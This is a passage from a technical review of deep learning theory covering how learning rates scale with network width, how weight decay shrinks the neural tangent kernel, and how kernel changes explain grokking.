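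Shallower networks followed the theory less closely. On MNIST, three- and four-layer networks stayed stable at learning rates that did not shrink with width, although in theory they should diverge once they are wide enough. One reason is that the predicted growth can take enormous widths to appear. Haas and colleagues extrapolated that, in a three-layer network with a constant learning rate of 0.0001, the initial output weights would dominate the updates up to a width of about 40 million.

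Adam requires a separate calculation because it moves every weight by about η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. A hidden unit with n inputs therefore moves by about ηn, so hidden layers learn features when η is proportional to 1/n. The best learning rates for deep fully connected networks trained with Adam scaled close to 1/n.

In the language models trained with Adam, however, the best learning rate fell only as about 1/√n. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the scale parameters of the normalization layers. Each one acts on a single activation, so it needs a learning rate that doesn't shrink with width, and a single rate for the whole network has to be a compromise. When they froze those parameters, the best rate scaled closer to 1/n. So the 1/√n scaling has different causes under SGD and Adam, and the bounded error of cross-entropy does not fully explain it in language models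 as people usually train them. The evidence for Adam is weaker, since they ran each language model only once.

The theory also predicts that under Adam at 1/n, the logits should still grow with width through the propagating update. In the language models they did not, because the vocabulary, and so the number of outputs, was much larger than the width, while the infinite-width limit assumes that the width is much larger than the number of outputs.

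### Giving each layer its own scale

The conflict in standard parameterization arises because layers that need different learning rates share one. The maximal update parameterization (μP) removes this conflict by setting the initial weights and the learning rate separately for each kind of layer.

The maximal update parametrization (µP) starts the output weights of a width-n network at size 1/n instead of 1/√n. The error then reaches a hidden unit through weights of size 1/n, so a step with learning rate η changes each of the unit's incoming weights by about η/n. Summed over n inputs, these changes move the unit by about η. With SGD, the later hidden layers can therefore use a learning rate that does not depend on width. The first hidden layer needs a rate proportional to n, and the output layer needs one proportional to 1/n.

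In the small linear network, the exact equations for the output and the kernel then contain no n at all. With label y and error e = f − y, one step on the input x = 1 gives

f′ = f − ηλe + η²e²f and λ′ = λ + ηe(ηλe − 4f).

The terms that vanish with width in NTK parameterization stay the same size here as width grows. The kernel therefore changes by an amount that does not shrink with width in any network whose output starts near zero and has to fit a nonzero label, even if the learning rate is below the critical value and there is no catapult.

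*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) studied how the kernel's largest eigenvalue moves toward the edge of stability in deep linear networks, with the width, input dimension and number of training examples growing together. Under μP the eigenvalue grew at a similar pace at every width, but under NTK parameterization its growth depended strongly on width. This helps explain why a learning rate tuned on a small network often works on a large one under μP, since the stability limit follows the same path in both networks if the largest eigenvalue does.

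Under μP the choice of loss should matter less, because squared loss no longer requires a learning rate so small that features stop changing during training. Haas and colleagues found this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the gap in training accuracy between cross-entropy and squared loss was smaller under μP than in standard parameterization.

### How large must a single step be?

Training has no time to diverge in a single gradient step, so researchers can use one to study how far the weights must move before the features change.

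In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) took one gradient step on the first-layer weights of a two-layer network with squared loss, then froze those weights and fitted the output weights to new data by ridge regression. The width n, the input dimension d and the number of examples m all went to infinity in fixed proportion. In this limit, the initial NTK and a wide range of other kernels can do no better than the best linear function of the input, so a network that does better than this linear function on a nonlinear target has learned something those kernels cannot.

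The output weights start small, much as in μP, and the step has size η√n. The gradient is almost a matrix of rank one, which means that it pushes every neuron along the same direction in input space. That direction is a noisy estimate of the linear part of the target. Ba and colleagues compared two scalings:

- With η constant, the weight matrix can gain one unusually large singular value, but no individual weight moves far. The test error falls, though never below that of the best linear function, and the gain disappears if the network is very wide compared with the input dimension.
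- With η proportional to √n, the total movement of the weights is comparable to their initial size, and every hidden feature changes by an ordinary amount. For some targets the network then beats the kernels.

When the activation function and the target were both the error function (a smooth S-shaped curve), the test error with the larger step shrank in proportion to d/m. Many other combinations of activation and target would need more than one step.

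Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, filled in the range between these scalings, with η proportional to nᵇ. The step shifts the input of neuron j by about ηaⱼ(β · x), where aⱼ is its output weight, of size 1/√n, and β is the shared direction. Expanding the activation function in powers of this shift gives one term for each power (β · x)ᵏ. Over the whole training set, the kth term forms a matrix of size about n^(kb + 1 − k/2), while the random initial features form one of size about n^(1/2). The kth term therefore stands out when

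b > (k − 1)/(2k).

The linear term appears when b is above 0, the quadratic term when b is above ¼, and the cubic term when b is above ⅓. In a simulation with b = 0.29, Moniri and colleagues saw two singular values separate from the rest, as predicted. They also proved that the network learns the quadratic part of the target once b passes ¼, so it learns features that those kernels cannot at learning rates well below the √n scaling.

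*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) shows that a larger step cannot make up for too little data. The step size in this paper is proportional to the network's width. With a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, one such step can learn only a single direction in input space. Learning several directions in one step takes at least on the order of d² examples.

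With further steps on fresh batches, the network can learn directions that build on earlier ones. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂, the network can learn x₁ first and then x₂, because the target is linear in x₂ once x₁ is known. If the target is x₁ + x₂x₃, knowing x₁ doesn't help the network learn x₂ or x₃, and it will not learn them in any fixed number of steps with batches of that size.

### Large steps that keep the kernel fixed

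Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024) that a network can stay in the kernel regime even when the learning rate is large enough to make the loss rise and fall.

The analysis begins with logistic regression, where the model is linear and its kernel can never change. The inputs have length at most 1, and a straight boundary separates the two classes with margin γ. Gradient descent then converges at any fixed learning rate, because every step moves the weights along a separating direction by at least γ times the step's length. Even a step that overshoots makes some progress in that direction.

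The loss also becomes flatter as the predictions improve. Each example contributes p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the probability given to the wrong class, and this is never more than the example's loss. Once the average loss is below 1/η, the sharpness is too, which puts it under the stability limit of 2/η. From then on the loss falls steadily. Under squared loss, a linear model's sharpness is constant, so it cannot drop below the limit during training.

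A learning rate η large enough to cause an unstable phase can even reach a lower loss in the same number of steps. For large η, the unstable phase lasts at most a number of steps proportional to η, and the loss then falls roughly as 1/(ηt) after t further steps. With T steps in total, setting η in proportion to T therefore gives a loss of about 1/T², ignoring logarithms. Wu and colleagues also constructed a two-example dataset on which any fixed learning rate small enough to keep the loss from rising reaches a loss no lower than about 1/T.

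The argument needs separable classes, unlike the two-input dataset on which Huang and colleagues found a catapult phase.

Wu and colleagues extended the result to a two-layer ReLU network in NTK parameterization, training only the first layer. Over T steps, the weights move a total distance of order η/γ, apart from slowly growing terms. That distance is spread over n neurons, so a typical neuron moves by about η/√n. If the width n is at least of order η², the network stays close enough to its initial kernel for the linear argument to apply.

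The required width grows only as the square of log T when the learning rate η is constant, but as T² when η is proportional to T. The constants are very large (the theorem requires more than 26 billion times η²/γ⁸ neurons), and the condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so a narrower network may also stay in the kernel regime. Wu and colleagues suggest that large steps help networks of limited width leave the kernel regime early in training, but they did not prove this.

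### Large compared with what?

A learning rate can be large compared with the critical value, or large enough to change the hidden features in a single step. These thresholds depend on width in different ways. For hidden layers after the first, trained with SGD, they scale as follows:

| Parameterization | Critical rate for squared loss | Rate at which one step changes the features |
|---|---|---|
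| Standard | 1/n | 1/√n |
| NTK | constant | √n |
| μP | constant | constant |

The first two rows describe the same networks, with learning rates that differ by a factor of n. Wu and colleagues require n to be at least of order η², so η can be at most about √n. Haas and colleagues reached the same threshold by a different method.

Under squared loss, training above the critical rate either changes the kernel within about log n steps or diverges. Under cross-entropy, a wide network can train between the two thresholds, where its outputs swing widely but its kernel hardly changes. Ignoring constants, this range runs from roughly 1 to roughly 100 at width 10,000 in NTK parameterization. In their cross-entropy runs, Lee and colleagues allowed rates of four or eight times the squared-loss critical value, which would fall well inside this range.

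## Why does weight decay make the kernel drift from its starting value?

Weight decay shrinks the weights directly, and the kernel shrinks with them, even when the training error is zero. A large learning rate, by contrast, changes the kernel through growing training errors. In *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020) worked out how fast weight decay shrinks the kernel in an infinitely wide network in NTK parameterization.

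### From Euler's identity to the decay of the kernel

Take a homogeneous network of degree k, such as a ReLU network with k layers and no biases, so that f(aθ) = aᵏ f(θ). Differentiating both sides with respect to a and then setting a = 1 gives Euler's identity:

θ · ∇f(x) = k f(x).

For f = uv, for example, the left side is u·v + v·u = 2uv, and k is 2. Each derivative of f is also homogeneous, with degree k − 1, so the identity holds one level up as well:

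∇²f(x) θ = (k − 1) ∇f(x).

Now train on squared loss plus the penalty (ρ/2)|θ|², with steps small enough to treat as a continuous flow. The weights follow

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) − ρθ,

where rᵢ is the error on example i, and t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Multiplying by ∇f(x) and using Euler's identity on the last term gives the change in the output:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) rᵢ − kρ f(x).

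The sum over examples is ordinary kernel learning. The extra term pulls every output toward zero, and the pull is stronger in deeper networks.

The kernel is the inner product of two such gradients. By the second identity, decay shrinks each of them at the rate (k − 1)ρ, so

dΘ/dt = −2(k − 1)ρ Θ + T.

T collects the terms through which the training errors change the kernel. They involve second derivatives of f and are of order 1/n, so they vanish at infinite width and leave

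Θₜ = exp(−2(k − 1)ρt) Θ₀.

In a very wide network, the loss gradient barely moves any single weight, so weight decay of strength ρ leaves each weight close to exp(−ρt) times its starting value after time t. The kernel of a k-layer network is homogeneous of degree 2(k − 1) in the weights, so it shrinks to about exp(−2(k − 1)ρt) times its starting value. With ρ = 0.01 and t = 50, which is 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, each weight keeps about exp(−0.5) = 0.61 of its starting value. The kernel falls to about 0.61² = 0.37 of its starting value in a two-layer network and 0.61⁶ = 0.05 in a four-layer network.

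Every entry of the kernel shrinks by the same factor, so its eigenvectors and the ratios between its eigenvalues do not change. This is a simpler change than the rotation toward the labels that Jiang and colleagues measured at the edge of stability. An infinitely wide network with weight decay learns no new features and gradually loses its ability to learn from the ones it has.

### The conjecture behind the proof

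The argument needs T to stay negligible during training as well as at the start. To show this, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari assume a conjecture by Dyer and Gur-Ari about averages over the random initial weights. Take a product of m factors, each of them f or one of its derivatives, and link two factors whenever they share an index that the product sums over. The linked factors form clusters. If E clusters have an even number of factors and O clusters an odd number, the conjecture bounds the average by order

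n^(E + (O − m)/2).

The kernel has two linked factors, so its exponent is 1 − 1 = 0 and the kernel is of order 1. T has three linked derivatives, so its exponent is (1 − 3)/2 = −1. T also contains the error term f − y, but the extra f forms its own odd cluster and leaves the exponent unchanged.

By Euler's identity, weight decay only adds a multiple of the product to the product's rate of change, so it cannot change the exponent of n. All time derivatives of T at the start of training are therefore also of order 1/n, and the exponential follows from the Taylor series of Θ in t.

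Aitken and Gur-Ari proved the conjecture for networks with polynomial activations, which include linear ones. For ReLU networks the support is numerical.

### Why the output fades to zero

With weight decay, the error modes of squared loss still evolve separately. If fᵢ and yᵢ are the parts of the output and the labels along the kernel's i-th eigenvector, with initial eigenvalue λᵢ, then

dfᵢ/dt = λᵢ exp(−2(k − 1)ρt) (yᵢ − fᵢ) − kρ fᵢ.

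The pull on the output toward the label weakens exponentially, while the pull toward zero remains a constant multiple of the output. The pull toward zero eventually becomes the stronger of the two. For k ≥ 2, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari used the exact solution to prove that every mode of the output on the training set goes to zero.

A linear model has k = 1, so the exponent is zero and the kernel never shrinks. The two forces then balance at fᵢ = λᵢ yᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ), which is the ridge regression solution. The table gives results from solving the equation with λᵢ = 1, ρ = 0.01, a label of 1 and an initial output of 0.

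| Time t | ρt | Two-layer kernel, relative to its start | Output, two layers (k = 2) | Output, linear model (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

By t = 50 the kernel has shrunk by almost two thirds, but this has barely affected the output, because the learning force of 0.37 is still far stronger than weight decay's pull of 2ρ = 0.02. The two become equal at about t = 196, or at about t = 54 in a four-layer network.

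Modes with eigenvalues below ρ never get near their labels, whether or not the kernel shrinks. Modes with eigenvalues between ρ and those of the fastest modes are still improving when the fastest modes have begun to fit their labels less well. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari expect the total training loss to reach its minimum at a time proportional to 1/ρ and then rise.

Normalization layers change a network's degree k. If batch normalization acts just before the output layer, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari treat the network as having k = 1. The infinite-width theory then gives a constant kernel and a ridge regression solution, as for a linear model. If the output does not depend on the scale of the weights, k is 0 and the formula predicts that the kernel grows as exp(2ρt) instead of decaying.

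### How long the match lasts

While ρt is small, the kernel's relative change is about 2(k − 1)ρt. At ρt = 0.01, that is 2% for two layers, 6% for four and 13% for eight. The time needed to learn a mode is roughly 1/λᵢ, so if training stops early enough, a network with weight decay can still follow the ordinary kernel prediction for every mode whose eigenvalue is well above kρ. The first rows of the table show this early stage.

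A fixed ρ combined with long training breaks the match. The kernel prediction holds in the limit of large width only if ρt goes to zero.

With standard parameterization, if the learning rate η shrinks as 1/n to stay below the critical value and the decay coefficient ρ is the same at every width, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηρ that also falls as 1/n. The drift over a fixed number of steps therefore disappears as the network widens. It returns if ρ grows with n, which it must do to reproduce the NTK-parameterized penalty.

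### Pulling the weights toward their starting point

In a wide network, the anchored penalty has a very different effect from ordinary weight decay. It pulls the weights toward θ₀, where the kernel has its starting value, rather than toward zero, so it helps keep the kernel approximation accurate.

*Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) analyses the anchored penalty for the linearized network. If the initial output is zero, gradient descent with any learning rate up to 1/(λ + ρ), where λ is the kernel's top eigenvalue, converges to kernel ridge regression with the initial kernel and a ridge of ρ (λ² in the paper's notation). For the mode in the table, training under the anchored penalty matches the linear model's column exactly and stays at 0.99, while weight decay with the same coefficient shrinks it to zero.

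Hu and colleagues define the network as the scaled difference between two copies with identical starting weights, so that its initial output is exactly zero. The copies then train separately, and the kernel is the same as that of one copy.

They also found a second method that gives the same solution. Each training example gets its own adjustable number bᵢ, starting at zero, and training fits f(xᵢ) + √ρ bᵢ to the label. The bᵢ fit part of each label, and testing uses f alone. On the linearized network, the weights follow exactly the same path under both methods.

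Their experiments used deliberately corrupted labels, which an unregularized network eventually memorizes. A wide two-layer network trained to distinguish the digits 5 and 8 had almost the same test error under both methods, as the theory predicts, and its error was much higher without regularization. The two methods differed somewhat for an 11-layer convolutional network trained with SGD, perhaps because of the gradient noise or the finite width. The weights of both networks moved little, so these networks were probably in or near the kernel regime. Hu and colleagues thought their third network, a ResNet-34, was probably not in or near that regime.

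Lee and colleagues saw no gain in accuracy from an anchored penalty, so ridge regression with the initial kernel probably doesn't supply whatever ordinary weight decay adds.

### Replacing what decay removes

A network can also keep its kernel under ordinary weight decay if something restores the size of the weights. *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2020) studies training that adds Gaussian noise to every weight at each step.

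The amount of noise is the important part. Each step multiplies a weight by (1 − ηρ) and adds noise with variance 2ηρ. If the training data exert no force, the variance settles at

v = (1 − ηρ)² v + 2ηρ, which gives v ≈ 1.

Because the weights started with variance 1, the noise adds exactly as much variance as decay removes. Each weight's correlation with its starting value still falls as exp(−ρt), to 0.61 at ρt = 0.5 and to less than 0.01 at ρt = 5. But the kernel of a wide two-layer network is an average over hidden units, so it depends only on how the weights are distributed and doesn't change when every unit is replaced by a fresh draw from the same distribution.

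With noise and decay together, training minimizes

loss + ρ × KL(p, p₀),

where p is the current distribution of the weights, p₀ the initial one, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In effect this is an anchored penalty on the distribution.

Chen and colleagues multiply the output by a scale factor α. They prove that when α is large enough, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel, down to a floor proportional to ρ²/α². The divergence between p and p₀ stays below a bound proportional to 1/α² throughout training.

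The theorem covers infinitely wide two-layer networks with smooth, bounded activations such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. We can also conclude little from it about ordinary training with weight decay, since the noise in SGD comes from the choice of batch and nobody matches the size of that noise to the decay coefficient. Still, the proof identifies shrinking weights as the source of the drift, because weights can move far from their starting values without changing the kernel as long as they do not all shrink.

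### The number of steps to the best accuracy

The theory gives weight decay a natural time scale of 1/ρ, or 1/(ηρ) steps. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari looked for this time scale in practical networks trained with cross-entropy loss. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units on 512 MNIST images, and a Wide ResNet and two smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For each combination of learning rate and decay coefficient, they recorded how long the network took to come within half a percentage point of its best test accuracy.

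With plain SGD, the number of steps was close to c/(ηρ) over six orders of magnitude in ηρ, with c a constant for each network and dataset. Dividing the decay coefficient ρ by ten therefore made training about ten times longer. Some runs lasted about 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when 300 is usual for a Wide ResNet. Reducing the coefficient did not lower the best accuracy, and a small coefficient often gave higher accuracy than no decay. With a fixed number of epochs, however, accuracy was highest at an intermediate coefficient, because weaker decay didn't have time to take effect.

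The law also makes it possible to choose the coefficient with little compute. A Wide ResNet trained with momentum and ρ = 0.01 reached its best accuracy after about 0.66 epochs, so ρ times the number of epochs was 0.0066. For 500 epochs of training, the estimated coefficient is therefore 0.0066/500 ≈ 0.000013. For training lengths from 50 to 2,000 epochs, coefficients chosen this way gave accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of those from tuned coefficients. The method did a little worse when the learning rate fell during training. In one such case, the estimate was 0.0001 but the best value was 0.0005, and accuracy was 96.0% instead of 96.7%.

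These runs are weaker evidence about the kernel than the six orders of magnitude make them seem, because Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari measured accuracy and did not track the kernel. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so a network whose outputs all shrink by the same factor keeps the same accuracy. The theory predicts some loss of accuracy only because different modes fade at different times.

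A time of 1/ρ also has simpler explanations. In an overparameterized network, many directions in weight space have almost no curvature, and the penalty gives them a curvature of ρ. Gradient descent needs about 1/(ηρ) steps to settle along these directions, even in a linear model. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari considered this explanation and found it insufficient, because in some runs accuracy peaked and then fell well before training converged. However, the Wide ResNet does not fit the kernel explanation well, because networks of this type normally have batch normalization just before the output layer. This puts them closer to k = 1, where the kernel should not decay.

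The law failed in two cases. A fully connected network with only 64 units per layer, trained on CIFAR-10, followed it for large coefficients, but the time stopped growing once the coefficient fell below a certain value. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet did not catch up at small coefficients however long it trained. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari think both networks were too small for their data.

### A network with 100,000 hidden units

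A more direct test compared the formula with a real training curve. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000 to tell even digits from odd ones in a small subset of MNIST, with ρ = 0.002. They computed the initial kernel on 200 images with a network of width 5,000 and solved the equation for the output with k = 2 and with k = 1.

The training loss followed the k = 2 curve down to its minimum and for part of the rise that followed. The k = 1 curve was nearly the same until the linear model had almost finished training, then levelled off while the other two rose. Stopping at the minimum would therefore give a trained network that still resembles the linear model. Late in training, the network also departed from the k = 2 curve. Its loss rose less than the theory predicts, and its output did not go to zero. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari attribute these differences to finite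 width.

The small linear network from the study of catapults shows why that is plausible. Its output is f = (u · v)/√n on the single input x = 1, and the label is now 1. Training stops when the loss gradient balances the decay on every weight:

(1 − f) v/√n = ρu and (1 − f) u/√n = ρv.

Either all the weights are zero, or u = v and

f = 1 − ρ√n.

Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari's appendix has this with the opposite sign. With ρ = 0.01, the output can settle at 0.9 for a network of width 100 and at 0.5 for a network of width 2,500. At widths of 10,000 or more, it can settle only at zero.

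So a network's output decays to zero if its width exceeds about 1/ρ². For ρ = 0.002 this threshold is 250,000. The MNIST network is narrower than that, so the small model predicts a final output above zero. The comparison is only rough, because the small model has one training example and no ReLU.

Deeper linear networks need a smaller ρ to keep their output from going to zero at large width. With k layers and width n, ρ can be at most of order n^(−(k−1)/k). Ignoring constants, this limit at width 10,000 is 0.01 for two layers and 0.001 for four.

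### A nonzero predictor at infinite width

In the kernel regime, the effect of weight decay always outweighs that of the training data eventually, because decay removes a fixed fraction of every weight per unit of time, while the data move each weight by only about 1/√n. In a feature-learning limit, the data have a stronger effect, which can be enough to counteract decay.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, showed this with a parameter γ₀ that sets the strength of feature learning. They divide the output of an NTK-parameterized network by γ₀√n and multiply the learning rate by γ₀²n, so with a larger γ₀ the loss starts to fall at the same speed but the weights move further. As γ₀ approaches zero, the infinite-width network enters the kernel regime, and weight decay takes both the kernel and the output to zero.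 If γ₀ stays fixed as n grows, the network learns features much as in μP, and the kernel and output can both end at nonzero values.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, solved the simplest case, a two-layer ReLU network with one example and label 1. The final output is

f = 1 − ρ/γ₀

if γ₀ is larger than ρ, and zero otherwise. With ρ = 0.01, an infinitely wide network ends at 0.99 for γ₀ = 1, at 0.5 for γ₀ = 0.02, and at zero for γ₀ = 0.01 or less.

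This formula matches the one for the small linear network. An ordinary NTK-parameterized network of width n has γ₀ = 1/√n, so the formula becomes 1 − ρ√n. The finite networks above kept a nonzero output because their finite width allows some feature learning, which disappears as the width grows.

The formula also shows that the order of limits matters. If training time goes to infinity first, the output stays at 0.9 as ρ and γ₀ go to zero with ρ always a tenth of γ₀, but it is zero if ρ is always twice γ₀. If training time is held fixed while ρ and γ₀ go to zero, the output approaches the ordinary NTK prediction in both cases.

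Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the theory on two-layer ReLU networks of width 1,000 with a decay coefficient of 1. Networks with larger γ₀ reached a lower final training loss. Their final kernels were also better aligned with the labels, because the parts of the kernel that are useful for the task grow back while the rest decays.

Once training has stopped at such a point, the network is a kernel method again. Setting df/dt to zero in the equation for the output gives, for every input x,

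f(x) = Θ∞(x, X) (Θ∞ + kρI)⁻¹ y,

where Θ∞ is the final kernel. This is ridge regression with a ridge of kρ, and the derivation works at any width for a homogeneous network with squared loss. In the linear network of width 2,500, for instance, the kernel falls from about 2 to 0.02, and 0.02/(0.02 + 2 × 0.01) is 0.5, as before.

Without weight decay, the condition df/dt = 0 holds for any network that fits its training data perfectly, and it does not constrain the output at a new input. Lauditi and colleagues tested a two-layer network of width 5,000 with and without weight decay, training it on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's test outputs when ρ was above zero, but not when ρ was zero.

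With weight decay, the final kernel is thus guaranteed to predict the trained network's outputs, while the initial kernel no longer does. The final kernel is hard to know in advance because the balance conditions allow many final states, and the one the network reaches depends on its training history. In one of Lauditi and colleagues' examples, a linear network whose weights started with a Laplace distribution still had non-Gaussian activations after it converged. To compute the final kernel Θ∞ without training a network, they follow the activations and gradients through the whole of training, which takes computation that grows as the cube of the number of examples times the number of time steps. The equations come from dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics, and Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their derivation is not fully rigorous.

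## What do weight decay and learning rate do together after the training data are fitted?

A network can keep changing long after it has fitted its training data. A clear example is grokking, in which test accuracy stays near chance well after training accuracy reaches 100%, then rises steeply. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic. A common task is addition modulo 97, in which the network must add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after dividing by 97. Researchers train it on some of the 9,409 possible pairs and test it on the rest.

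In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), Lyu, Jin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 1,024 on 40% of the pairs, using full-batch gradient descent and cross-entropy loss. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% only after about ten million steps. The learning rate η was 0.002 and the decay coefficient ρ was 0.0001, so ηρ times the number of steps was by then about 2, and decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights to about 14% of their size. The jump therefore came on the time scale 1/(ηρ) on which weight decay shrinks the kernel.

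Lyu and colleagues found that the jump in test accuracy came later when they made the initial weights up to 100 times larger or used weaker decay. Stronger decay made the jump come earlier, up to the point where the network could no longer fit its training data. With no decay, the network still generalized in the end, but test accuracy rose gradually.

### From the initial kernel to a small-norm solution

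To explain the delay, Lyu and colleagues studied a homogeneous network whose initial weights are α times a fixed vector, with α very large and an initial output of zero. They trained it by gradient flow with a small ρ. Decay shrinks the initial weights to α exp(−ρt). While they are still large, a tiny change in the direction of the weight vector is enough to fit the labels, so the network is lazy and its predictions match regression with the initial NTK. The kernel shrinks during this phase, but that hardly affects the predictions as long as it remains much larger than the penalty. The factor α exp(−ρt) falls to 1 at

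t = (log α)/ρ,

and from then on the network cannot keep fitting the data without changing its features.

The theorem applies in the limit of large α. For squared loss, the predictions equal those of the initial kernel at any fixed fraction of this time below 1. Shortly after this time, there is a moment when the weights are close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that fit the data. The delay can be any fixed fraction of (log α)/ρ, however small, so the change looks sudden when plotted over the whole run. In an infinitely wide network in NTK parameterization, the output instead decays to zero. Here the width is fixed, so the weights eventually become small enough that fitting the data changes them substantially.

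One of the test cases was a 97 × 97 multiplication table with 5% of its entries known. In the kernel phase, the model fits the known entries and fills in zero elsewhere. Small weights favour low-rank tables, in which a few patterns generate all the rows, and a multiplication table has rank one. With α = 10, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0001, the formula predicts the change at about 230,000 steps. In the experiment, the model fitted the known entries within about ten steps, and the test loss fell after about a million. The formula applies in the limit of infinite α, so a gap of this size is not surprising at α = 10.

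The late solution can also generalize worse than the early one, which Lyu and colleagues called misgrokking. They built a classification task that suited the initial kernel and trained a diagonal linear network on 32 examples of it. Test accuracy reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) argue in *To Grok Grokking* that the general theorem does not prove grokking, because first-order conditions do not guarantee that the weights are the smallest possible. The result for table completion is stronger because Lyu and colleagues also proved that training eventually recovers a low-rank table from enough entries, although their proof gives no estimate of how long this takes.

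### Grokking without weight decay

A kernel phase can also end without weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks by plain gradient descent with no weight decay and still found grokking in both modular arithmetic and polynomial regression. The weight norm increased during training, so shrinking weights cannot have caused the late improvement.

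In the polynomial task, the label depends on the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. If the inputs have D coordinates, the initial kernel needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn such a function, while a network that learns features needs only a number proportional to D. When the number of training examples is between these two, the network can reach a low training loss with its initial kernel but can generalize only after its features have changed.

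Kumar and colleagues varied three things:

- The scale of the network's output. A larger factor, and so lazier training, lengthened the delay. With a small factor, training and test loss fell together. In the limit of an infinite factor, the network never improves on its initial kernel.
- The fit between the initial kernel and the labels. Grokking needs a poor fit, since otherwise the kernel solution generalizes at once.
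- The number of examples. With too few, the network never generalizes, and with very many, training and test loss are almost the same throughout.

The output scale had the same effect in networks trained on handwritten digits, in a one-layer transformer, and in networks trained to imitate another network. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large initial weights delay generalization for the same reason. Their evidence comes mainly from experiments, and an analysis of the polynomial network supports them. That network's output and kernel depend only on two averages over its hidden weights.

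Without weight decay, only training error moves the weights, so in these runs some error had to remain after the kernel phase for the weights to keep changing. The early fit did leave some error. Weight decay guarantees that some error remains.

### How the remaining error rebuilds the kernel

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, developed this into a mechanism with three steps.

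The first step concerns the error that decay leaves behind in a homogeneous network of degree k with squared loss. Suppose the kernel is fixed, and take the part y of the labels that lies along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ. The push toward the label and decay's pull toward zero balance when the error is

r = −[kρ/(Λ + kρ)] y.

The output falls short of the label by the fraction in brackets. For a two-layer network with ρ = 0.01, the shortfall is 1% in a direction with Λ = 1.98 and 10% in a direction with Λ = 0.18. The network can still classify all its training examples correctly, because it predicts the class with the largest output.

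(These units assume a loss summed over examples and outputs. Averaging the loss makes the same coefficient much stronger. In one of Pracher and colleagues' runs, a coefficient of 0.000025 corresponds to ρ ≈ 2.9 here.)

In the second step, the remaining error changes the kernel, which it cannot do in an infinitely wide network in NTK parameterization. For one direction in a two-layer network, Pracher and colleagues approximate the change by

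dΛ/dt = −a r − 2ρΛ,

where the coupling a measures how strongly an error along that direction changes the kernel there. The error r is negative, so if a is positive, the first term makes Λ grow while the second makes it shrink.

Take a = 0.1 and y = 1. At Λ = 0.18, growth is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and decay is 0.0036, so Λ rises. At Λ = 1.98, growth is only 0.001 and decay is about 0.04, so Λ falls. Growth and decay balance at Λ ≈ 0.31. If a direction plays no part in the labels, no error offsets its decay, and it shrinks towards zero. The kernel therefore changes shape as well as size, because only the directions needed to fit the labels persist.

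Decay is proportional to ρ, and the remaining error that drives growth is approximately proportional to it. In the example, Λ takes a time of about 18 to rise from 0.18 to 0.25, or about 32 with half the decay. Since t is the learning rate times the number of steps, the number of steps this rise takes is roughly proportional to 1/(ηρ).

The third step connects the kernel to test accuracy. As Λ grows, the network expresses more of the corresponding part of the labels, and a test prediction becomes correct when the correct output becomes the largest. If this happens for many test examples at about the same value of Λ, a smooth change in the kernel produces a sudden jump in accuracy. Pracher and colleagues replace the separate values for each test example with a single threshold. If weight decay is so strong that Λ stops growing before it reaches the threshold, the network never generalizes.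 In the example, with a threshold of 0.25, this happens when ρ is 0.075 or more.

### Three assumptions about the growth equation

The formula for the remaining error is a theorem for a fixed kernel. The growth equation is an approximation, and it needs further assumptions:

- One direction at a time is enough. The direction has to remain an eigenvector of the kernel, and most of the error that drives it has to lie along it.
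- The coupling a is positive. Homogeneity does not guarantee this, and with a negative coupling the remaining error would shrink the kernel.
- The coupling stays roughly constant during the transition, and the error adjusts faster than the kernel does.

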